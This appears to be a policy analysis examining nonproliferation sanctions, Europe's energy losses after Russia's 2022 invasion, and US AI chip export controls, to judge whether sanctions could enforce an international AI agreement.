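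Taiwan had started its nuclear weapons programme in the late 1960s in response to China's nuclear test. It relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and in September 1976 it promised Washington not to extract plutonium, but it later secretly resumed the work. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its research reactor. Miller concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a credible threat of sanctions can stop an ongoing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were.

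Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, isn't sure that Taiwan underestimated it. Taiwan may have believed the threats all along and expected to hide the work, or feared that the United States would abandon it no matter what Taiwan did. Miller acknowledges that he mostly infers what target states believed from their behavior, because few of their documents are public.

These successes cost the sanctioning state almost nothing, and they are old. The United States has not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998 (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

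### Pakistan and the war next door

Pakistan began its programme in January 1972, weeks after it lost a war with India and lost the territory that became Bangladesh. The United States cut off aid in 1977, resumed it in 1978 after France backed out of selling Pakistan a plutonium plant, and cut it off again in April 1979 over Pakistan's secret uranium enrichment plant.

In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan resistance. Congress waived the sanctions in 1981, and the Reagan administration gave Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. A 1985 law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to certify. Pakistan lost around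 $570 million in aid a year, about 1.4% of its GDP. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the United States imposed new sanctions. The United States lifted most of them after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

Washington held back from pressing Pakistan in the 1980s to protect its war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, not to save money, so its Stakes in that war must have been larger than its Stakes in stopping a Pakistani bomb. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* examines four American efforts from the 1970s, including those in South Korea and Pakistan, and attributes their mixed results partly to Washington's failure to put nonproliferation consistently first. A state that violated an AI agreement could expect similar exceptions if it had a useful military base or a near-monopoly on rare earths.

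### Libya and North Korea

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The UN had sanctioned it from 1992 to 1999 over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie in Scotland, and American sanctions continued after that. Libya's government claimed that the UN sanctions alone had cost it about $33 billion, roughly a year's output, though it had reason to exaggerate. The sanctioning states avoided the largest cost to themselves because the Security Council never banned Libyan oil exports, on which Italy and Germany relied.

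Libya's decision also came nine months after the United States invaded Iraq and two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libya's uranium programme. The programme Libya gave up was still far from producing a bomb.

North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. The Council imposed its heaviest sanctions in 2016 and 2017, when it banned North Korea's main exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil. Exports fell by about 90% between 2016 and 2018. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. In February 2019 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close his main nuclear complex in return for relief from most of these sanctions. President Trump refused the offer, and North Korea kept its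 weapons.

China bore most of the Senders' cost, since it accounted for more than nine tenths of North Korea's trade. That trade was worth about $6 billion in 2016, or around 0.05% of China's GDP. Even so, enforcement has weakened. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022. Russia then began buying North Korean artillery shells for its war in Ukraine, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement that October, but it has no UN authority.

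Russia voted for all of these sanctions between 2006 and 2017, but it stopped enforcing them when it needed the target's help in a war, as the United States had done with Pakistan. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that American nonproliferation policy is also becoming less effective because the balance of power is shifting, US politics is more polarized, and other countries see American leadership as less legitimate.

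### Iran: the same pressure with opposite results

Iran is the best evidence that sanctions can change a determined Target's behavior. The sanctions the UN imposed from 2006 mostly covered nuclear and missile goods. Iran's losses became much heavier in 2012, when the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank and the European Union banned imports of Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013, and its economy shrank by about 9% in the two years to March 2014. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on ending the sanctions through talks. Iran agreed to an interim freeze that November.

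Under the final agreement of July 2015, Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100. It shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and agreed not to enrich above 3.67% (weapons need about 90%). The Senders also made a concession by allowing Iran to continue enriching uranium, which the Security Council had demanded since 2006 that it stop. Miller acknowledges in the book that inducements were important.

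The United States took care to limit what its sanctions on Iranian oil cost it. Its 2011 law let the president penalise buyers only if he found that the market had enough oil from elsewhere, and it exempted countries that significantly reduced their purchases. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all continued to buy some. If, for illustration, the loss of Iranian oil raised the world price by $10 a barrel, the United States paid about $27 billion more for its net imports in 2012. That is less than 0.2% of its GDP, or about a twentieth of the estimated first-year cost of a Taiwan blockade.

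Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran's oil exports, which had recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day, fell below 500,000 within about eighteen months. Early estimates showed the economy shrinking by about 6% a year in 2018 and 2019, though later revisions show a smaller decline. Iran kept to the limits for a year and then exceeded them step by step. It began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021 and had more than 400 kg of it by June 2025. Petrovics (2021) warns in *The Right Tool* that some kinds of pressure may provoke more proliferation.

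The two rounds of sanctions did comparable damage to Iran's oil exports. In 2013 Iran could end its losses by conceding, but in 2019 it had already conceded and was losing the revenue anyway. The European governments also opposed the second round, though many of their companies left Iran to avoid American penalties.

The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement included a procedure called snapback, which let any participant restore the UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it, and the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, three months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Russia and China refuse to recognise them. An AI agreement could copy snapback to get around a veto, but it can't make governments that oppose the sanctions enforce them.

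The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and economic pressure is now part of a war. The Russian magazine Expert reports that Trump announced a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, suspended it on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July, after a preliminary deal collapsed. During the pause, Washington licensed sales of Iranian oil through 21 August, according to IANS's *US Eases Iran Oil Sanctions Amid Talks* (2026).

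By October consumer prices in Iran were 88.7% higher than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Tehran hasn't given way. Its foreign ministry refuses to discuss the nuclear programme until the war and the blockade end, India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* reports. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi says that Iran's highly enriched uranium will stay in the country, according to Fakti's *Tehran insists on a diplomatic solution*. He has also said that making Iran's enemies lose faith in sanctions is a more important mission than negotiating, the Russian news site Vestnik Kavkaza reports.

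The states imposing sanctions on Iran bear a heavier burden than they did in 2012. IBTimes UK puts November oil exports from the Persian Gulf at about 80% of their pre-war level, with roughly two thirds of those shipments passing through the Strait of Hormuz in convoys protected by the US Navy. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described a drain on American military stocks and political support as early as August. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* reports that Congress will probably refuse more money for the war in the new year. Trump said on 1 December that he no longer needed an agreement and would keep the blockade "as long as we need". *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) observes that each government acts as if time were on its side.

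### Relief that didn't last

In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller adds a third condition to his theory: the Target must believe that it can avoid sanctions by complying. He thinks the United States has badly damaged that belief:

- Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003.
- North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 deal, while Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. North Korea secretly began enriching uranium in the meantime.
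- Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.
- Iran was complying with the 2015 agreement when the United States left it.

Miller suggests giving Congress a say in each deal, so that the next president finds it harder to abandon, and providing sanctions relief promptly. A state that violated an AI agreement would know the same history, and a Sender that relies on denial already has trouble promising relief.

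### What each side lost

| Target | The Target's loss | The Senders' loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Almost none | Almost none | Cancelled the plutonium plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Almost none | Almost none | Stopped, resumed in secret, stopped again |
| Pakistan, 1990–98 | Aid worth about 1.4% of GDP a year | Influence in Pakistan, but no money | Tested a bomb |
| Libya, 1992–2003 | About a year's output, by its own claim | Small, since Libya still sold its oil | Gave up the programme |
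| North Korea, 2016–18 | About 7.5% of GDP | Around 0.05% of GDP for China, at most | Kept its weapons |
| Iran, 2012–15 | About 9% of GDP | Perhaps 0.2% of GDP for the United States | Accepted limits |
| Iran, 2018–19 | Up to about 12% of GDP | Small for the United States | Exceeded the limits |

The size of the Target's loss doesn't predict the result. No Sender in the table accepted a loss close to 1% of its GDP, even to stop states it regarded as dangerous. Senders may have been unwilling to accept larger losses, or they may not have needed to because the Targets were small.

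Iran's case shows that a government with high Stakes can accept partial limits under economic pressure. The cases of Pakistan and North Korea show that a Sender's resolve can collapse when another war becomes more important. But none of the cases isolates the effect of sanctions, since Libya had just watched the invasion of Iraq, Iran had been allowed to keep enriching, and South Korea feared losing American troops. None of the Targets was a great power either. The nearest example is China, which tested its first bomb in 1964 despite almost fourteen years under a full American trade embargo and the withdrawal of Soviet technical help four years earlier. Washington had imposed the embargo over the Korean War, though, so it wasn't a test of nuclear sanctions.

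### What would be different with AI

Whether sanctions work depends most on the violator's economic weight. Iran produced less than 1% of world output in 2012, whereas China produces about 17%. By Miller's measures, a state like Taiwan or South Korea that broke an AI agreement would depend heavily on the United States and would probably give way to a threat, as both did in the 1970s. China has no American troops or aid to lose. It resembles the insulated regimes that went ahead with nuclear weapons programs, except that it trades far more and still needs foreign chipmaking equipment. Sanctions might therefore keep most members of an AI agreement in line but fail against China, whose violation would matter most.

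Unlike a bomb, a prohibited AI model could also bring in revenue that helps a state withstand sanctions, and the companies that sell it would lobby to keep it. Some of their customers might be in the Sender's own country. But a Sender could offer a share of the benefits, as in Tan's model, whereas few states can offer a substitute for a nuclear deterrent.

Inspectors can weigh uranium, and seismographs can detect nuclear tests. Satellites can see a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, so a coalition enforcing an AI agreement might have to impose sanctions on weaker evidence. Efforts to block supplies can also look like they are failing when they are working. In the 1990s an international effort intercepted weapons-related goods on their way to Iraq, and according to Arms Control Association's *Bombs, Carrots, and Sticks*, Washington took each discovery as a sign that Iraq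 was hiding more. Governments could misread each seized shipment of smuggled AI chips in the same way.

Some nuclear programmes were slow enough for sanctions to affect them. Pakistan took 26 years from starting its programme to testing a bomb. Iran agreed to the interim freeze sixteen months after the European oil embargo took full effect in July 2012. If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow 16-fold in sixteen months.

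## Europe's energy losses in the 2022 sanctions on Russia

None of the nuclear cases cost a Sender as much as 1% of its GDP. The conflict with Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 has probably cost Europe more than that. But European governments chose only a small part of the loss, so its size is a poor measure of what rich democracies will pay when they think a great deal is at stake. The governments banned Russian coal and most Russian oil, which they could buy elsewhere, and kept buying gas, which they couldn't easily replace. Russia then cut off most of the gas.

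### What the EU banned and what Russia cut off

Before the war Russia supplied about 30% of the energy Germany used, including 55% of its natural gas, 34% of its oil and 26% of its coal. The EU treated each fuel differently:

| Russian export | EU decision in 2022 | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Import ban, adopted in April | August 2022 |
| Crude oil by sea | Import ban, adopted in June | 5 December 2022 |
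| Refined oil products | Import ban, adopted in June | 5 February 2023 |
| Crude oil by pipeline | Exempt | |
| Natural gas | Exempt | |
| Nuclear fuel | Exempt | |

Hungary held up the oil ban for most of May 2022, until the other governments exempted pipeline oil, which also supplied Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Five EU members had Soviet-designed reactors that ran on Russian fuel.

The G7 countries and the EU also capped the price of Russian crude at $60 a barrel from December 2022. Western companies could ship and insure Russian oil for buyers elsewhere only if it sold for less than that. The cap was meant to reduce Russia's income while keeping its oil on the world market, so that prices in the Senders' countries wouldn't jump. The United States had the same worry when it let some countries keep buying Iranian oil in 2012.

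The gas crisis began before the invasion. According to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), the Russian state company Gazprom held back almost 20% of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe from the summer of 2021. Gas prices rose from under €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of that year to nearly €150 in December. In spring 2022 Gazprom stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles. It cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the main pipeline to Germany, to 40% in June, then to 20%, and stopped it completely on 31 August. Underwater explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later.

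### The cost that economists expected

Two weeks after the invasion, Bachmann, Baqaee, Bayer and colleagues (2022) estimated in *What if?* that Germany would lose 0.5% to 3% of GDP in the short run if it stopped importing Russian energy at once. In their main model, the loss stayed below 1%, or €80 to €120 per person over a year. If industry found it very hard to replace gas, the loss was 2% to 2.5%, or about €1,000 per person.

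These estimates depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace one input with others. Moll and Schularick, who also worked on the 2022 forecast, illustrate this with an economy in which gas accounts for 1% of costs and its supply falls by 20%. If nothing can replace gas, a fifth of machines and workers stand idle, and output falls by 20%. With an elasticity of 0.05, which is still very low, output falls by only 2.7%.

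Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, made the most pessimistic official forecast. Its *Potential macroeconomic consequences of the war in Ukraine* (2022) modelled an EU embargo on all Russian goods, with oil above $170 a barrel and gas at about €300. It forecast German output up to 5% below its expected level and inflation 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher for two years. The Irish Times' *Bundesbank warns Russian gas embargo would cost Germany €180bn* reports that the simulation assumed industry couldn't replace Russian gas for three consecutive quarters.

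Germany kept buying Russian gas amid a dispute over how much a sudden stop would cost. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of up to 12% of GDP, and the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't work. In May, his economic adviser Jörg Kukies said nobody would ever be able to tell whether a sudden stop would cost 2% of GDP or 10%.

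Moll and colleagues blame this partly on the government's decision to consult energy and chemical companies first. These companies had bet heavily on Russian gas and gained from exaggerating how much Germany needed it. By July, BASF was telling investors that its largest plant could run on half its usual gas, and that the company could import ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, from its own factory in the United States.

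### The cost that followed

Germany's economy grew by close to 2% in 2022. It shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter, after Russian gas deliveries had stopped, and then stagnated. In March 2022, the European Central Bank had forecast growth of about 3% for Germany that year, so the shortfall was about one percentage point, compared with five points in the Bundesbank's scenario.

Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Norway and suppliers of shipped liquefied natural gas (LNG) covered much of the remaining shortfall. Chemical and glass production fell by up to 20%, but total industrial output fell only slightly because manufacturers imported the missing materials. Poorer countries suffered too, because Europe outbid them for LNG, and Pakistan and Bangladesh had power cuts.

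The government also designed its subsidies to preserve the incentive to save gas. It paid each household the difference between the market price and 12 cents per kilowatt-hour on 80% of its past gas consumption. A household that had used 10,000 kilowatt-hours and now faced a price of 25 cents got €1,040 however much gas it went on to use, so it still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it cut. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, considers such policies essential to the mild outcome, because forecasts like the one from March 2022 assume that high prices still reach consumers.

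GDP understates the damage, because a country that pays more for imported gas gets poorer even if it produces as much as before. German spending on gas rose from about 1% of national expenditure to about 4% at the peak, and real wages fell by about 4% in 2022, the steepest drop since the Second World War. Inflation in the euro area reached 10.6% that October. Economists who compare German output with their estimate of its path without the crisis put the one-year loss at around 4%, though this depends on their assumptions about that path. The figure is within the Bundesbank's range and above the top of the March 2022 range.

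In a published comment on Moll and colleagues' paper, the economist James Hamilton agrees that the 2022 forecast proved largely correct. He objects that its simple version assumes workers and machines stay employed, which rules out a recession. Moll and colleagues accept part of this criticism and say that leaving out the effect of lower consumer spending is probably the biggest gap in their analysis.

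Governments also borrowed heavily to protect consumers. EPRINC's *EU (plus Norway and the U.K.) National Fiscal Policy Responses* (2023), using data from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, put the relief at 4.4% of the region's GDP and 7.4% of Germany's. The final update of Bruegel's *National fiscal policy responses to the energy crisis* (2021) cut the total from €758 billion to €651 billion, about 3.8% of the region's GDP, and the German figure to €158 billion, about 4.4% of Germany's GDP.

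These sums show what governments were ready to spend to keep voters and firms on their side. Most of the money went from European taxpayers to European consumers, so the sums aren't a loss on top of lower output. They include money set aside but not spent, and they cover September 2021 to January 2023, so some of the relief came before the invasion.

### Chosen and imposed costs

The sanctions the EU chose cost it little by comparison. Oil was about $80 a barrel when the ban on seaborne Russian oil took effect, less than on the eve of the invasion. German exports to Russia and Ukraine together had been worth less than 1% of GDP, and exporters found other buyers for some of the goods they had sold to Russia. Nearly all of the remaining loss came from gas, which the EU had decided not to sanction.

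Germany could probably have stopped buying Russian gas in April 2022. It imported about 100 terawatt-hours from Russia between April and August, and still had 160 in storage at the end of the following winter. Moll and colleagues calculate that an April ban would have left the stores a quarter full then. Ministers couldn't have known that in advance. An earlier stop would also have raised prices sooner, and Hungary and Slovakia might have found it harder to cope.

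The refusal is only weak evidence about Germany's Stakes. If ministers thought a gas embargo would cost 3% of GDP and had a 5% chance of making Russia withdraw, then by the Cost tolerance formula the embargo was worth imposing only if a withdrawal was worth at least 60% of a year's GDP to Germany. At a cost of 10%, withdrawal would have had to be worth at least two years' GDP. Supporters of an embargo wanted denial more than coercion. They argued that every euro Russia earned from energy paid for the war, so an embargo would help even if President Vladimir Putin didn't change his mind.

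In the gas dispute, Russia was the Sender and Europe the Target. Russia cut off gas to some countries and offered Germany gas through Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline that the German government had refused to approve. Germany didn't accept, and the EU kept its sanctions. European governments therefore endured losses from Russian retaliation that they had been unwilling to inflict on themselves in March. A coalition enforcing an AI agreement might likewise be more willing to bear losses after the Target retaliated than its earlier caution suggested, so a Target would be unwise to count on that caution.

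### Who was willing to pay

Scholz said that sanctions must not hurt European countries more than Russia's leaders, which set a limit on what Germany would do. Other leaders asked voters to accept a sacrifice. Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, asked in April 2022 whether Italians preferred peace or having the air conditioning on. Kaja Kallas, then prime minister of Estonia, said that gas might be expensive but freedom was priceless.

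Most Europeans continued to support the sanctions as their bills rose. In the EU's Eurobarometer surveys, support for economic sanctions fell from about 80% in spring 2022 to a little over 70% a year later. In a German poll in July 2022, about 70% wanted to keep supporting Ukraine even if energy prices rose. In a German survey experiment from the same month, people would pay just over €30 a month for sanctions. But some 70,000 people protested in Prague that September against the government and energy prices, and support for Germany's far-right AfD party doubled during the crisis.

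Dependence on Russian energy doesn't explain which governments were most willing to pay. Lithuania had once bought all of its gas from Russia, and its exports to Russia and Ukraine were worth over 9% of its GDP. Yet in April 2022 it became the first EU country to stop importing Russian gas. All three Baltic states kept pushing for harsher sanctions even after their inflation passed 20%. Hungary and Slovakia, which were also close to Russia and dependent on its energy, resisted them. Spain and Portugal were far from Russia and needed little of its gas. Large majorities of their voters backed sanctions, but Spain bought more Russian LNG after the invasion than before.

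The Baltic states had been part of the Soviet Union until 1991, and their governments feared that Russia would attack them next. Their support for sanctions is some of the best evidence that a government that thinks its survival is at stake has a higher Cost tolerance. But the same fear had led Lithuania to open an LNG terminal in 2014 so that it could manage without Russian gas, which made sanctions cheaper. It's hard to tell how much Lithuania would have paid without the terminal.

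### The sanctions in late 2026

The EU has since moved to end its purchases of Russian gas. In October 2025 it agreed to ban Russian LNG in stages, with long-term contracts ending in January 2027. A law adopted in January 2026 extends the ban to pipeline gas from autumn 2027, more than five years after the EU refused to sanction Russian gas in March 2022. When the law was adopted, Russia's share of EU gas imports had already fallen from about 45% in 2021 to about 13%.

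Sanctions need the consent of every member, and Hungary and Slovakia have repeatedly used this rule to hold them up. Slovakia delayed a package in July 2025 to win guarantees about gas, and Hungary blocked another in February 2026 after Russian oil stopped reaching it through Ukraine. The other members therefore passed the gas law as trade and energy legislation, which needs only a qualified majority, and Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. The exemption for pipeline oil was supposed to give Hungary time to find other suppliers, but Hungary's dependence on Russian crude rose from about 60% before the invasion to over 85% in 2024.

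Other members also defend their own interests. On 13 July 2026 several foreign ministers said that the economic interests of individual countries were the main obstacle to the 21st package, according to Radio Svoboda's *У Євросоюзі погодили 21-й пакет санкцій проти Росії*. The EU adopted the package ten days later. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *21st EU Sanctions Package* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the package adds 41 vessels to the list of banned ships and suspends the regular adjustment of the oil price cap until July 2027. The cap normally follows the market price, which the war in Iran had pushed up, so the suspension presumably keeps the cap lower than it would otherwise be.

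The most recent measures cost the EU very little. In October 2026 it froze the assets of 826 companies and 743 people, Pro TV's *UE aprobă cel mai mare pachet de sancțiuni individuale împotriva Rusiei* reports. Kallas, now the EU's foreign policy chief, called it the largest single expansion of the sanctions list since the war began. In November the EU added another 12 people and 101 entities, including nearly 50 Russian banks and financial institutions, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU sanctions 113 individuals, entities financing Russia's war*. EU governments have been more cautious about the Russian central bank's assets, most of which are held in Belgium. In December 2025 they decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using those assets, largely because Belgium feared it would have to repay Russia.

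Energy prices have risen again because of the war in Iran. Bruegel's *2026 European energy crisis fiscal response tracker* (2026) counts more than €11.8 billion in relief so far, less than 2% of what governments set aside in the earlier crisis. The new shock may be smaller, or governments with more debt may be less willing to shield voters from it.

### Why Russia didn't comply

The International Monetary Fund forecast in April 2022 that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year. It shrank by 1% to 2%, then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024 and about 1% in 2025. Much of the growth came from weapons production and military pay, which do little for most people's living standards. Russia also lost access to about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and Gazprom lost most of its European market.

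The slow start of the energy sanctions helped Russia. It earned record export revenue in 2022 because prices were high, and it had nine months between the invasion and the ban on seaborne oil to find new customers. India bought almost no Russian crude before the war, but by 2023 it was getting over a third of its crude imports from Russia. Moll and colleagues cite an estimate that an oil embargo and price cap immediately after the invasion could have cut Russia's oil earnings by up to $50 billion, or about a third.

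Putin's Stakes were probably too high for such losses to change his mind. He had claimed that Ukraine's alignment with the West threatened Russia's existence, and withdrawing could have endangered his own position. He also had little reason to expect full sanctions relief, since the G7 had said it would keep Russia's reserves frozen until Russia paid for the damage to Ukraine. Even a much heavier embargo might therefore have worked only by denial, leaving Russia with less money for the war.

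### From gas to chips

Europeans could see what they were paying to oppose. Hamilton suspects that many Germans saved gas out of civic duty because they had watched tanks drive into peaceful villages. Evidence of a prohibited training run would be much weaker. Even in early 2022, several European governments doubted American intelligence that Russia was about to invade, although commercial satellite images showed Russian troops. A Sender that expected catastrophe would have to persuade its allies and voters without pictures of any harm.

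Substitution is an even larger difference. Moll and colleagues draw an encouraging lesson from the gas crisis for a future conflict with China, namely that market economies adapt better than people expect. But Germany had to do without only about a fifth of its gas. Their formula gives much worse results for larger cuts in an input that makes up 1% of costs:

| Fall in supply | No substitution | Elasticity of 0.05 | Elasticity of 0.1 |
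|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% |

A Sender that lost half its supply of advanced chips or refined rare earths could thus lose far more output than Germany did, if they were at least as hard to replace as gas. Real losses would probably be smaller than in the last row, because countries can import finished goods and the model has only one kind of output. But the comparison with gas still looks too optimistic, because Norway could pump more gas within months, while a new chip factory or rare-earth refinery takes years to build. The Sender would need stockpiles and new refineries in place before the dispute, as Lithuania had its LNG terminal.

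If denial took away half of a Target's chips, the same formula implies that the Target would lose a much larger part of its AI programme than Germany lost of its economy, because chips account for a large share of the cost of training an AI model. Russia could sell its oil to India instead of Europe, but a violator has few other places to buy the most advanced chips.

The EU's pace would be a problem for enforcing an AI agreement, though. It took over nine months to stop buying seaborne oil after an undeniable invasion. At the four-month doubling rate, AI time horizons would grow about fivefold in that time. Governments would probably first consult chip companies with large sales in the violator's market, which would have the same reasons as BASF to call a ban unaffordable. An AI coalition could commission independent cost estimates and agree on compensation before any violation, which Germany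 had not done before it lost its gas.

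## US chip controls: which costs Washington accepted and which it refused

Russia imposed most of Europe's energy losses, but the US government chose nearly all the losses from its controls on AI chips. Since October 2022, it has kept American companies from selling their best chips to China in order to stay ahead in AI. The controls are the one direct test of what a state will give up for an AI lead, but they don't enforce an agreement. China never promised to limit its AI development, and Washington hasn't named a concession that would end the controls, so they work by denying China the chips.

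### From the first rules to the global rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* calls the rules the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. Three weeks before they were issued, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The country had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead.

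Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that fell below the limits. In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to stop those sales and extended the licence requirement to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered chipmaking machines. BIS said the rules of both years were meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". This aim is narrower than the dominance belief suggests, since a government can want to keep advanced chips from a rival's army without thinking that AI decides everything.

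The Biden administration avoided one of the larger costs of its chip controls from the start by granting waivers to Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies make a large share of their memory chips in China, and the waivers let them keep bringing in American equipment.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. The rule made exceptions for destinations that accepted security conditions, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The new administration refused to lose sales and goodwill outside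 China. As a result, Reuters reports, data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy.

### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rules. Officials cited the risk that buyers would use it in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement was in effect a ban until July, when Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets.

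In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into force on 15 January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that enough chips remain for American buyers, have the chips tested in the United States and check who will use them, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The United States also raised its tariff on the same class of chips, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The government presumably collects its share through this tariff, since the chips pass through the country for testing.

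Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to licensing data released by a House committee. At Barnett's upper figure of 100,000 chips to train a leading model, that is enough to train about nine at once. But approved chips aren't necessarily delivered, and Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s.

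### The rule on remote access

The government tightened the controls again on 31 May, when BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies outside China also need licences. The guidance didn't cover renting.

BIS (2026) announced a rule on renting on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. It has two main parts:

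- A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to compare chips. That is about 760 H200s. The requirement also covers chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS chose these countries because of the risk that chips would be diverted.

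The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's press release. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule "that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and had asked Congress for new authority to control such rentals.

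Nvidia was unusually weak at the time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the same article. Huang returned after eleven days with Trump's help. The US put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and several export control bills gained support in Congress, including one that would require chips to report their location. Nvidia has opposed that requirement, although it already offers customers software that can report a chip's location.

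### How much computing power got through

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling another 22%, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting republished by Mint. If these estimates are roughly right, almost half of that computing power comes through channels that the controls left open or were supposed to close.

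The United States made little effort to stop the smuggling. In 2025 it had eight export-control officers stationed abroad, and only one of them covered Southeast Asia. According to an indictment, an officer who visited a company's warehouse there in December 2025 saw dummy servers carrying stickers peeled off the real ones. Prosecutors say the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The case is continuing.

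The number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. Even at $1 million each per year, 65 officers would cost about 0.0002% of GDP. Better enforcement was therefore affordable, and a government that thought a small amount of extra computing power could decide the AI race would presumably have paid for it much earlier.

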